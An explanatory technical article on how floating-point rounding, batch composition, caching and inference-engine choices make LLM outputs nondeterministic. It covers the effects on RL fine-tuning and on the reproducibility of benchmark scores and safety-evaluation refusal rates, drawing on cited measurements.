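# How numerical precision and nondeterminism affect the reproducibility of RL fine-tuning and safety evaluations

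## What is rounded inside a language model, and what would reproducing its behaviour mean?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting it piece by piece. It combines numbers derived from the prompt with billions of learned numbers, called weights, through multiplication and addition. The computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so it slightly rounds the results of most of these operations. Different programs and chips round at different points, so two machines with the same weights and prompt can produce different text.

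Rounding matters for reinforcement learning (RL), which fine-tunes a model by rewarding its better answers, because RL software usually computes the model's probabilities in two separate programs that round differently. It also matters for safety evaluations, where an evaluator runs a set of prompts, counts how often the model refuses a harmful request, and publishes the rate as a property of the model. If rounding alone changes some of the answers, that rate also depends on the computer set-up.

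Rounding differences are easy to confuse with the effects of quantization or of different software defaults. In quantization, a developer deliberately stores weights or other values in fewer bits to save memory and time. With different defaults, two programs may format the prompt differently or cut answers off at different lengths, and their outputs would then differ even if the arithmetic were exact.

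### How a computer stores a number

A floating-point number has a sign bit, some exponent bits and some mantissa bits. The exponent selects a power of two, so the number of exponent bits sets the format's range. The mantissa selects one of 2^M evenly spaced values between that power and the next, where M is the number of mantissa bits. The gap between neighbouring numbers near x is therefore 2^(⌊log₂|x|⌋ − M), where the half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The gap doubles at every power of two. Each extra mantissa bit halves it, so the format rounds less coarsely.

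Four number formats recur in work on language models. The bit counts for FP32 come from *Unit Scaling* (2023), a paper on low-precision training. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the two 16-bit formats. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) defines E4M3, the 8-bit format it recommends for weights and intermediate values.

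| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Smallest normal number | Largest number | Next number above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.00000012 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | about 0.00006 | 65,504 | 1.00098 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.0078 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | about 0.016 | 448 | 1.125 |

BF16 has as many exponent bits as FP32 and so nearly the same range, but its steps are eight times coarser than those of FP16. In FP16, very small gradients (the values a training program uses to adjust each weight) round to zero unless the program first multiplies them by a scaling factor. BF16 doesn't need this scaling, and Qi and colleagues say it became the usual format for training because of this convenience.

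E4M3 has such a narrow range that software normally rescales each array of numbers before converting it. Even then, two programs that both use E4M3 can convert the same number differently. *Golden Ruler* (Vasilev, 2026) gives the example of 1000, which is too large for the format. AMD's software converts it to 448, while Google's JAX converts it to "not a number", an error value. The industry specification permits both.

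### Why the order of addition matters

Between 256 and 512, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 2 apart, so 257 has to be rounded. It is exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule rounds a tie to the neighbour whose last mantissa bit is zero, which is 256. So (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, because the result of each addition rounds back to 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. The two sums would be equal in exact arithmetic. Floating-point addition is not associative, so how the numbers are grouped can change the result.

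FP16 would give the correct answer for this sum in either order, because its numbers are 0.25 apart at 256. Extra bits of precision shrink the problem but don't remove it. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test on eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders in ordinary Python arithmetic produced 102 different results, all tiny.

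Real hardware also rounds less often than the BF16 example suggests. Language models spend most of their time on matrix multiplications, in which each output is a sum of many products. Chips commonly keep the running total in FP32 and round to 16 bits only when they write the result to memory. *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017) found that some networks needed this to keep their accuracy. The order of addition then changes only the last digits of the FP32 total, but occasionally that changes the rounded result. If one order gives 256.99997 and another gives 257.00003, the stored BF16 values are 256 and 258.

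### From numbers to text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary, it computes a score, the logit, for how well that token would continue the text. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. The probability of token v is exp(z_v/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_u/T) over all tokens u, where z is the logit and T the temperature. A low temperature concentrates probability on the tokens with the highest logits. At temperature zero, the program takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. The gap between the two highest logits is the logit margin. If the margin is small, a small numerical change can swap the order of the top two tokens. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the answer may then differ too.

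An inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, is the software that does this work. It runs kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most models. For speed, the engine processes many users' requests together as a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which a kernel adds numbers. The serving configuration is everything besides the weights and prompt that can affect the output: the engine, its version, the numeric format, batch size, hardware and decoding settings.

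Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, measured how much rounding changes the logits. They gave the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 500 questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark and recorded all 152,064 logits for the first token of each answer. For each question, they found the largest change in any logit relative to FP32. This averaged 0.033 in FP16 and 0.257 in BF16, a ratio of about eight, as expected from their mantissa lengths. Rounding the weights of the main layers to E4M3, a form of quantization, raised the average to 0.97.

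Their largest shift came from the implementation of attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones. A textbook implementation rounds a large intermediate table to BF16 between two multiplications, while modern fused kernels keep those values in FP32. With the textbook version, which is also nominally BF16, the average largest change from the FP32 reference was 2.07. In full FP32, the two implementations agreed to within 0.0001. Readers can therefore infer rather little from "BF16" on a data sheet about how much rounding takes place, or where.

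### One step of reinforcement learning

RL fine-tuning starts from a model that can already write fluent text. In each step, an inference engine, called the sampler, generates several responses to each prompt. A reward function scores each response; for a mathematics problem, it may be a short program that checks the final answer. A second program, the trainer, then runs the same responses through its own copy of the model, recomputes the probability of each token, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. It sends the new weights to the sampler for the next step. Developers use two programs because specialised engines generate responses faster than general training software. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that they are up to 12 times faster.

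In the vocabulary of RL the model is a policy, π, which assigns a probability π(y|x) to each response y to a prompt x. The trainer follows the policy gradient, the average over sampled responses of

A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x).

The first factor, the advantage, measures how much better y scored than expected. The second is the direction in weight space that raises the probability of y fastest. The average is correct only if the responses are on-policy, meaning they come from the same policy the trainer is updating. When the sampler and the trainer give slightly different probabilities to the same tokens at the same weights, the responses are slightly off-policy. Researchers call this difference in probabilities the training-inference mismatch.

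The most common algorithm for training reasoning models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. If one of four responses earns a reward of 1 and the other three earn 0, the mean is 0.25, so the correct response has an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.25. Some versions also rescale these values by the spread of the group's rewards. To limit changes to a token's probability, the trainer divides its current probability by its probability when the sampler generated it, and stops pushing that token further once the ratio leaves a band such as 0.8 to 1.2.

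Rounding happens again in this loop when the trainer changes the weights, and RL updates are tiny. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. Adam, the usual optimizer, changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, and a typical learning rate in RL is 0.000003. If the trainer stored its weights only in BF16, every one of those steps would round back to 0.02.

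Narang and colleagues had encountered this problem in FP16 and proposed the now-standard remedy. The trainer keeps FP32 master weights, adds each update to them, and makes a rounded 16-bit copy for the heavy computation. In their test on Mandarin speech recognition, training with master weights matched full FP32 training, while updating the FP16 weights directly reduced accuracy by 80% in relative terms.

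The sampler still receives only the rounded copy. In the example above, the master weight has to drift in one direction for about 20 steps before the BF16 copy changes. Miahi and Belilovsky found this pattern in five models from three families, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. Nearly every weight had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the BF16 weights stayed bit-identical from one step to the next. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, used a lower learning rate and saw even fewer changes, 0.4–0.5% of weights per step. All six open-source RL frameworks they examined make the copy this way. Miahi and Belilovsky see the unchanged weights as a benefit because they don't need to be sent over the network, whereas Gao and Gao regard the sampler's delay as a defect that slows learning and sometimes wrecks it.

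### Four levels of reproduction

To "reproduce" a model's behaviour can mean at least four different things:

1. Identical bits: every logit matches exactly.
2. Identical text: the tokens match, though the logits behind them may differ.
3. The same score within error: individual answers may differ, but the accuracy or refusal rate agrees to within its statistical uncertainty.
4. The same conclusion: the claim drawn from the scores survives, for example that one model is safer than another.

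The level of reproducibility needed depends on the purpose. An RL trainer works with probabilities, so matching text is not enough if the logits differ. An engineer tracing a fault may need to reproduce the exact tokens, which is the reason *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) gives for what it calls bitwise replay. For science in general, *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) places the requirement at the top level, where independent investigators reproduce an experiment if they reach the same conclusion, even when their raw outputs differ.

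A mismatch at one level often disappears at the next. When Wu and Xu moved their model from FP32 to BF16, the logits shifted, but the most likely first token stayed the same on 491 of 500 questions. Complete answers have many more chances to diverge. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports only 41% agreement between BF16 and FP16 outputs from the small model TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat, although repeated BF16 runs always agreed. An evaluator who reruns one configuration and finds no variation therefore still doesn't know what a different configuration would produce.

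Scores vary less than the text they are based on. Verma ran three models on five sets of 200 school mathematics problems, with and without prefix caching, which reuses earlier computation when several prompts begin the same way. The text differed on 34–47% of problems, but each model's average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, which was within the variation between sets. Numeric format also made little difference to the scores that Qi and colleagues obtained from a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the model averaged 29.9% in BF16, 30.9% in FP16 and 28.4% in FP32. FP32, the most precise format, scored lowest, but the spread of 2.5 percentage points is less than the 3.3 points that one of the 30 problems is worth.

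Average accuracy can stay nearly the same while individual answers change. For one of Verma's models, turning caching on changed 1.5% of answers from right to wrong and about 1.4% from wrong to right. Each of these is a label flip, a prompt whose judged outcome differs between two configurations. The net shift, what remains after flips in opposite directions cancel, was only 0.1 points. The flips don't matter for comparing average accuracy, but they do matter to someone who needs to know whether a model will refuse one particular dangerous request.

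Reproducing results at a lower level also does not guarantee reproducing them at a higher one. Verma also scored a single fixed set of outputs with three rules for finding the final answer in the text, and accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 90.4%. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports a similar failure one level up. The paper audits its research team's own ranking of eight model variants by how consistently they analysed the structure of prompts. The full ranking did not hold up, and other headline results depended on undocumented choices, such as how long to wait before classing a slow model as unavailable.

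Exact repetition can mislead evaluators. With greedy decoding, a model may return the same harmless answer every time, yet assign substantial probability to unsafe answers that appear only when users sample at a higher temperature. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) therefore argues that evaluators should reproduce the distribution of a model's answers, with its uncertainty, instead of a single string. This is the better target for a deployed system that samples its answers, but it does not help an engineer find out why two runs at temperature zero disagree.

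## Why does the same prompt get different answers at temperature zero?

Commercial services often return different texts when a user sends the same prompt to the same model twice, even with greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. Open-source engines can do so too, even on a researcher's own GPU.

The common explanation is that a GPU's cores work in parallel and finish in an order that varies from run to run. If each core adds its part of a sum to a shared total as soon as it finishes, using an operation called an atomic add, the order of addition varies too. Floating-point addition is not associative, so the total can change with the order.

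In September 2025 Thinking Machines replied that this does not happen in ordinary text generation. Its engineers multiplied the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits every time. Atomic adds cause run-to-run differences, but the forward pass, which turns a prompt into logits, typically contains none. Programmers can avoid them with little loss of speed, because a batch usually involves enough separate sums for each core to compute whole sums by itself. When it doesn't, a kernel can split a sum into parts and combine them in a fixed order. The main exception in language models is the backward pass of attention, which only training needs.

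Later experiments support the reply. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran every test sequence twice on its own before running it in a batch, and the two solo runs always produced the same tokens. Wu and Xu reran 25 prompts on each of nine configurations and got identical logits from all nine.

A busy server processes requests in batches, and the batch containing a given prompt can change from run to run. The forward pass returns the same output for the same batch, but each user controls only one request in it. Engines also regroup requests between tokens, as new ones arrive and old ones finish. Thinking Machines demonstrated the effect by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as the first of 2,048 rows. Mathematically, the other rows should not affect the first, but its results changed by as much as 1,669. Each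 result was a sum of 4,096 products that could each be as large as a million. Repeating the test on the same machine gives the same discrepancy. The server is therefore deterministic in that identical traffic produces identical answers, but each user's answers depend on other users' requests. CPUs and Google's TPU chips have the same problem.

The missing property is batch invariance. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) defines it as the requirement that, in a fixed hardware and software environment, a request's output be bit-for-bit identical regardless of the batch size, the other requests in the batch, and the request's position in it.

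A bigger batch doesn't always cause a bigger change. Verma ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B by itself, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and in a batch of 128 mixed prompts. Only the batch of 8 produced different text, starting at token 58. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty got identical error statistics from batches of 16, 32 and 64, which suggests that the software added numbers in the same order for all three. A kernel library has a limited number of such orders, and the batch determines which one is used for a request.

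### Where the batch enters the arithmetic

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *CoRun*. A kernel has to add four numbers, a, b, c and d, on a chip with two cores. If this is the only sum, the kernel gives half to each core and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch contains three more sums, the kernel can keep both cores busy without splitting any of them, so one core computes ((a + b) + c) + d. With the values 256, 1, 1 and 1 and BF16 rounding after each addition, the first order gives 258 and the second gives 256. With running totals in FP32, the differences are much smaller, but they arise in the same way.

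Operations that treat each number separately rarely cause trouble. That leaves three that add many numbers together: RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention.

RMSNorm rescales the list of numbers that represents a token. It squares the numbers, averages the squares, and divides the list by the square root of that average. In a large batch, each core handles whole tokens and adds up each token's squares in one fixed order. In a small batch, some cores would otherwise sit idle, so a fast kernel splits each token's sum across several cores, which changes the order of addition. An invariant kernel can keep each token on one core and leave the other cores idle, since a small batch finishes quickly anyway.

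In a matrix multiplication, every output number is a sum of K products. The kernel cuts the output into rectangular tiles and assigns each tile to a core, which adds all K products for every number in the tile. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers with tiles of 128 by 128 gives only 64 tiles, too few to occupy a large GPU. The library may then switch to split-K, in which several cores each add a share of the K products and the kernel combines their subtotals. The output has one row per token in the batch, so the number of tokens can affect whether the library switches.

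Batch size also affects which instruction the library uses. GPUs multiply small blocks of numbers in circuits called tensor cores, which have instructions for several block sizes. Each instruction may add its products in a different order. An instruction built for 256 rows would waste most of its work on a batch of 32, so the library picks a smaller one. For a single row, the fastest kernels often don't use the tensor cores.

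The invariant version uses the same tile size and instruction for every batch. Thinking Machines' implementation ran about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library, and the gap was larger at very small batch sizes. The slowdown depends heavily on matrix shape. Zhao and colleagues measured slowdowns of up to 36 times for matrix multiplications with very long sums and few outputs.

Attention is the hardest of the three. For each new token, the model compares a query vector with the key vectors of the tokens so far, then adds up those tokens' value vectors, weighted by the comparison. The engine caches keys and values to avoid recomputing them. This sum runs over the tokens in the text, so its order can depend on how the engine divides up a single request, as well as on the rest of the batch.

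Suppose the kernel processes keys in blocks of 32, and a request has 80 keys in the cache and 48 new ones. If the kernel processes the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the cached keys and two for the new ones, and the last block in each group is partly empty. Without a cache, the same 128 keys fill exactly four blocks, so the subtotals cover different keys. To prevent this, an invariant engine writes the new keys and values into the cache before running the kernel over one continuous list.

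*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect of cache reuse when no other request is present. Qwen2.5-7B received requests one at a time as it worked through 80 multi-step tasks with software tools. When the engine llama.cpp recomputed every prompt from scratch, repeated runs matched in every token and every reported probability. With 16-bit weights, 37.4% of the tasks took a different course from the recomputed version when the engine reused its cache for text it had already processed. Evaluators who run prompts one at a time to avoid batch effects can therefore still get different results because of caching.

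The batch also matters during generation, when each request contributes a single query. That is too little work to fill a GPU unless the batch is large, so kernels split the keys among cores. They usually choose the number of splits that would keep the GPU busy and divide the keys evenly, so 1,000 keys in four splits give 250 each. A busier server needs fewer splits per request, so the boundaries move. Thinking Machines fixed the size of the splits instead. With a size of 256, the same 1,000 keys always form three splits of 256 and one of 232, and only the number of splits grows with the text. Fixing the number of splits wouldn't be enough, because the boundaries would still depend on how many of the request's tokens the engine processes at once.

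Ordinary testing tends to miss these dependencies because it checks whether a kernel's result is close enough to a reference. Bao and colleagues examined 83 published kernels that AI agents had written and to which batch invariance applies. They confirmed violations in 19. One attention kernel set its number of splits by dividing a fixed target by eight times the batch size.

A tester can also miss the problem by choosing a sequence length and batch size at which it happens not to appear, so a null result in one setting is weak evidence about others. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on one type of NVIDIA GPU. With 384-token sequences, batching changed the margin between the top two tokens at about 54% of positions for batches of 8 or 16, but at none for batches of 32. With 512-token sequences, it changed no margins at any batch size they tried.

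### One prompt, a thousand completions

Thinking Machines used the vLLM engine to run the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, a large open-weight model, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at token 103, where the model gives the physicist's place of birth: 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of the city. The answers split only two ways at this point, so most of the 80 different texts must have come from later divergences. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

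That second result is the stronger evidence for the company's explanation. If another, unknown source of randomness had also contributed, changing the kernels would have reduced the number of distinct texts, but not to one.

The invariant kernels were slower. In a separate test, the company requested 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each from Qwen3-8B on one GPU. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel cut that to 42 seconds, about 60% longer than standard vLLM. The engineers had put little effort into speed, and attributed much of the slowdown to the unoptimized way vLLM called the attention code.

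Other measurements show a larger slowdown. Zhao and colleagues timed one generation step for a batch of 32 requests at 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels and 88.4 with invariant ones, mostly because of matrix multiplication. Their system avoids much of this slowdown by padding every generation batch to the same size. vLLM now offers invariance as an option on recent NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips, according to its *Batch Invariance* page. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode in SGLang built on the Thinking Machines kernels. Users who keep the default settings still get batch-dependent arithmetic.

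### When does a rounding difference change a token?

Most rounding differences don't change the output, because the same token still has the highest score. Wu and Xu proved bounds on how large a difference has to be to change it.

Let z be the logits from one configuration and z + ε those from another, where ε is the vector of changes in each token's logit. Adding the same amount to all logits does not change the probabilities, so the relevant measure is the span of ε, its largest entry minus its smallest. If m is the largest absolute change in any logit, the span is at most 2m, and it reaches 2m when one logit rises by m and another falls by m.

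Two standard measures describe how far apart the resulting probability distributions p and q are. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all tokens, which equals the most by which the probability of any set of tokens can change. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(p/q) when tokens come from p. At temperature T,

total variation ≤ span / (4T) ≤ m / (2T),

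KL divergence ≤ span² / (8T²) ≤ m² / (2T²).

The factor of 4 is easiest to see with two tokens. The probability of the first token is then an S-shaped function of the logit gap divided by T. The curve is steepest where the tokens are equally likely, with a slope of 1/4. Rounding can change the gap by at most the span, so it can change the probability by at most span/(4T). Wu and Xu's proof extends this bound to a vocabulary of any size.

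Neither bound helps at temperature zero, since both grow without limit as T shrinks. Under greedy decoding, the top token cannot change if the span is smaller than the logit margin. In the worst case, the top token's logit falls by m and the runner-up's rises by m, so a margin above 2m always guarantees the same top token.

When Wu and Xu changed only the batch size, the largest logit difference averaged about 0.28. With a difference of that size, the leading token's logit can fall by at most 0.28 and its rival's can rise by at most 0.28, so a greedy choice with a margin above 0.56 cannot change. At temperature one, the total variation between the two next-token distributions is at most 0.14 and the KL divergence is at most about 0.04. If the margin is below 0.56, the token changes only if the rival's logit rises enough relative to the leading token's to close the gap.

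Wu and Xu changed one feature of the configuration at a time and compared the first token of the answers for each of their 500 questions. Textbook attention is the version with the extra rounding step.

| What changed (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | Mean largest logit difference | Mean total variation | Greedy token changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook to fused attention, in FP32 | 0.00006 | 0.000003 | 0 of 500 |
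| FP32 to FP16 | 0.033 | 0.0012 | 3 (0.6%) |
| FP32 to BF16 | 0.257 | 0.010 | 9 (1.8%) |
| Hugging Face software to vLLM, in BF16 | 0.277 | 0.012 | 5 (1.0%) |
| Batch of 1 to batch of 50, in BF16 | 0.278 | 0.011 | 5 (1.0%) |
| BF16 to FP8 weights | 0.99 | 0.036 | 18 (3.6%) |
| Textbook to fused attention, in BF16 | 2.08 | 0.072 | 40 (8.0%) |

Changing the batch moved the logits about as far as converting the whole model from FP32 to BF16. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, found a similar result in the internal values of Gemma-3-4B, where changing the batch size had a slightly larger effect than the conversion. This can happen because two BF16 runs each have their own rounding errors and comparing them picks up both, whereas comparing a BF16 run with an FP32 run picks up mainly one.

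The changes in probability were far below the bounds. When the batch changed, the measured total variation averaged 0.011, while the bound allows an average of 0.139. The largest of the 152,064 logit differences usually belongs to a token the model would almost never choose, while most of the probability is on a few tokens whose logits moved less.

Answers with small margins were the most likely to change. The median margin was 2.31, and only 39 of the 500 questions had one below 0.25. Across the five FP16 and BF16 configurations that Wu and Xu compared with FP32 (leaving out textbook attention), the token changed on 7.7% to 23.1% of those 39 questions, depending on the configuration, and on none of the other 461. Larger perturbations also changed tokens with larger margins. Rounding the weights to FP8 changed tokens with margins up to 1, and BF16 textbook attention changed 2.7% of the tokens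 with margins above 1.

These figures cover one model and the first token of each answer, but longer tests gave consistent results. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's test of Qwen2.5-0.5B in FP16, batching changed the preferred token at 62 of 32,640 positions. All 62 had a margin below 0.05, compared with only 4.3% of positions overall. In a separate comparison of number formats over the same number of positions, the preferred token changed 320 times in BF16, 45 times in FP16 and never in FP32.

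Coarse formats can also turn a near-tie into an exact tie. BF16 logits between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so two tokens whose true scores differ by less than that may receive the same score. Of the 59 TinyLlama answers that diverged between BF16 and FP16 in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, 30 had a margin of exactly zero at the point of divergence. Where the answers agreed, the median margin was about 5.9.

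Quantization can increase the perturbation without making near-ties much more common. *Same Request, Different Answer* found that with four-bit weights, the share of tasks that diverged between cached and recomputed prompts rose from 37.4% to 82.5%. From 16-bit down to three-bit weights, near-ties became only about 1.2 times as frequent, while the cache's effect on the margin grew 4.9 times. Running the four-bit weights through the 16-bit kernels eliminated the extra divergence to within measurement error, so the divergence came mainly from the low-bit kernels' arithmetic rather than from the rounded weights.

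If small margins cause the changes, widening them should help. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested this by fine-tuning small models with a penalty on small margins. On school mathematics problems, the share of answers that changed with the batch fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, while accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The remaining changes occurred at the same small margins as before, so the training had made small margins rarer without changing how rounding affected those that remained.

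### How one token changes the rest of the text

A language model takes its own output as input. Once one run has written "Queens" and another "New York City", the two are continuing different texts, so they would keep differing even if all later arithmetic were exact.

It is less clear whether rounding errors also build up before the first differing token. *LLM-42* (2026), a paper on deterministic inference, describes small numerical drifts that propagate through layers and generation steps until they affect a token. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, looked for such a build-up in five models and found none from one token to the next. They compared the cached keys and values of a request in a batch with those from a batch-invariant run. The error stayed flat until the first differing token, where it jumped, by a factor of about 41 for keys and 44 for values in the last layer of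 Llama-3.1-8B.

They then tested how much of the later divergence came from those few tokens. In the batched run, they replaced the cached keys and values with those from the reference run, but only at the positions where the two runs disagreed. Every answer then matched the reference in all four models they tested. Llama-3.1-8B needed an average of one repair per answer, and the least stable model, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, needed 2.35. If errors had been accumulating throughout the cache, these repairs should not have been enough.

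Each token is another chance for a near-tie between candidates, so longer answers are more likely to diverge. Chu and colleagues found that batching changed the token at 0.3–1.3% of steps, counting steps only until the outputs diverged. For Llama-3.1-8B on competition mathematics, the rate was 0.48%. If every step carried that risk independently, 38% of answers would diverge within 100 tokens and 91% within 500. In practice the risk varies between steps, since many tokens only finish a word and have no serious alternative, but the calculation shows how a small rate per token can affect most long answers.

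Khatri observed the same growth over short continuations from three models of 4 to 8 billion weights. In BF16, changing the batch size altered the first token in 2.1% of cases, and by token 20 the two runs had different tokens in 25%. In FP16, the figures were 0.4% and 3.6%. In FP32, none of the 5,610 comparisons for each model differed.

The study mainly examined probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal values as input and that some developers use to detect misuse. At token 20, a probe's classification changed in 0.15% of cases where the two runs had produced the same tokens and in 12.9% of cases where they hadn't. Rounding therefore had little direct effect on the probes, and most of the changes came from classifying different text.

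Divergent answers can differ in length and content as well as wording. Among the 59 divergent TinyLlama answers, 24 pairs differed in length, one of them by 236 tokens. If the model is an agent, meaning it acts through software tools, the altered token may be part of a command. The tool then returns a different result, and the model continues the task from that result.

### Why sampling hides the effect

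Above temperature zero, two runs of the same prompt normally differ because the engine samples tokens at random. If two tokens each have a probability of one half, independent draws disagree half the time, and nobody would notice an extra disagreement caused by rounding.

Fixing the random seed makes differences in the logits visible again. One way to sample is to add a random number to each logit and take the token with the highest total. If the program draws the random numbers from a Gumbel distribution and multiplies them by the temperature, this reproduces the softmax probabilities exactly. *DiFR* (2025), a method for checking whether a provider runs the model it advertises, uses this procedure because a shared seed gives both parties the same random numbers, so any remaining disagreement over a token must come from the logits.

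The margin condition then applies to the totals. Suppose two tokens have logits of 5 and 4, so a perturbation of 0.28 cannot change the greedy choice. If the random numbers add 0.20 to the first and 1.15 to the second, the totals are 5.20 and 5.15, and the same perturbation can reverse their order. Sampling therefore moves the near-ties to different places in the text. No choice of random numbers can eliminate them, because draws from two distributions must disagree at a rate at least equal to the total variation distance between them. For Wu and Xu's change of batch size, at least 1.1% of first tokens must differ on average at temperature one, about the same as the 1.0% they found for greedy decoding.

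Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities directly by running test questions 50 times alongside other randomly chosen questions, on four models and four types of chip, including Huawei's Ascend 910. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably between runs, while those close to 0 or 1 barely moved, although the logits varied by similar amounts across the whole range. This happens because probability follows an S-shaped curve as the gap between logits changes. With two tokens at temperature one, a small change d in the gap changes a probability p by about p(1 − p)d. If d is 0.1, a probability of 0.5 moves by 2.5 percentage points and a probability of 0.99 moves by only 0.1 points.

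Fu and colleagues also found more variation in larger batches, but Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no increase between batch sizes of 2 and 64. This may be because Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty used sequences of a fixed length, while Fu and colleagues mixed different questions. A larger random mixture can produce a greater variety of shapes for the kernels to handle.

Fu and colleagues infer that rounding will have a "non-negligible impact" on sampled text, though they measured only probabilities. For an evaluator, the size of that impact depends on how choices between tokens with similar probabilities affect the result. If a single token determines whether an answer counts as a refusal, the expected refusal rate for that prompt can shift by at most the total variation at that token. Drawing more samples reduces the random error in the measured rate but does not reduce that shift.

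## How far do benchmark scores move with hardware, batch size and inference software?

Researchers who ran the same weights on different machines and engines found that benchmark scores differed by anywhere from zero to more than 16 percentage points. The largest differences came mainly from software settings that changed the prompt or how tokens were chosen. Rounding usually moved scores by less than one percentage point on tests with more than a thousand questions, but by much more on small tests.

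### One model on twelve set-ups

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models of 7 to 8 billion weights on mathematics and programming benchmarks with greedy decoding. Two were reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The twelve configurations combined two types of NVIDIA GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The number of GPUs matters because the inference engine splits large matrix multiplications between them and adds up the parts, which changes how the terms in each sum are grouped.

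The table compares one reasoning model with an ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size. MATH500 has 500 mathematics problems, and AIME is the 30-problem competition from 2024. Outputs for a problem count as divergent if the twelve configurations did not all produce the same text. The spreads are standard deviations across them.

| Model and format | Divergent outputs, MATH500 | Accuracy spread, MATH500 (points) | Accuracy spread, AIME (points) | Average length spread per AIME problem (tokens) |
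|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, BF16 | 99.6% | 1.04 | 9.15 | 9,190 |
| same, FP16 | 86.0% | 1.12 | 5.74 | 5,990 |
| same, FP32 | 5.8% | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, BF16 | 90.2% | 0.83 | 1.71 | 211 |
| same, FP16 | 37.6% | 0.36 | 0 | 48 |
| same, FP32 | 1.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In BF16, the models gave more than one output for almost every problem. FP32 removed most of this divergence, but less of it where answers were long. On the hardest programming problems, 24% of one reasoning model's outputs and 30% of the other's still diverged in FP32. FP32 also took about twice as much memory and time as BF16. The paper's LayerCast method partly avoids this by storing the weights in BF16.

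The paper's abstract reports "up to 9% variation" in accuracy. This figure is a standard deviation, and the gap between the best and worst scores was wider. On the six A100 configurations, the reasoning model in BF16 solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 AIME problems, or 36.7% to 53.3%. In FP32 it solved 13 every time. On MATH500, the same six BF16 runs ranged only from 85.4% to 88.6%.

The variation in length is a problem for research on shortening chains of thought, where the number of tokens is the result being measured. But part of the contrast between the two models comes from the experiment's output limits, which were 32,768 tokens for the reasoning models and 2,048 for the others.

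Yuan and colleagues found that token probabilities varied slightly more on A100s than on L40S GPUs, and slightly more with small batches than with large ones. They could not trace the changes in accuracy to any one feature of the hardware, because only some changes in probability alter a token, and only some altered tokens change the final answer.

### Why small tests swing and large tests look steady

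Suppose a new configuration changes the correctness of a share f of n answers, and each change is equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The expected net shift is zero, and its standard deviation is √(f/n). If 20% of answers flip, that is:

| Test | Questions | Typical net shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 8.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 198 | 3.2 |
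| MATH500 | 500 | 2.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 1.2 |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 14,042 | 0.4 |

On MMLU, about 2,800 answers would have changed, yet the score would look stable.

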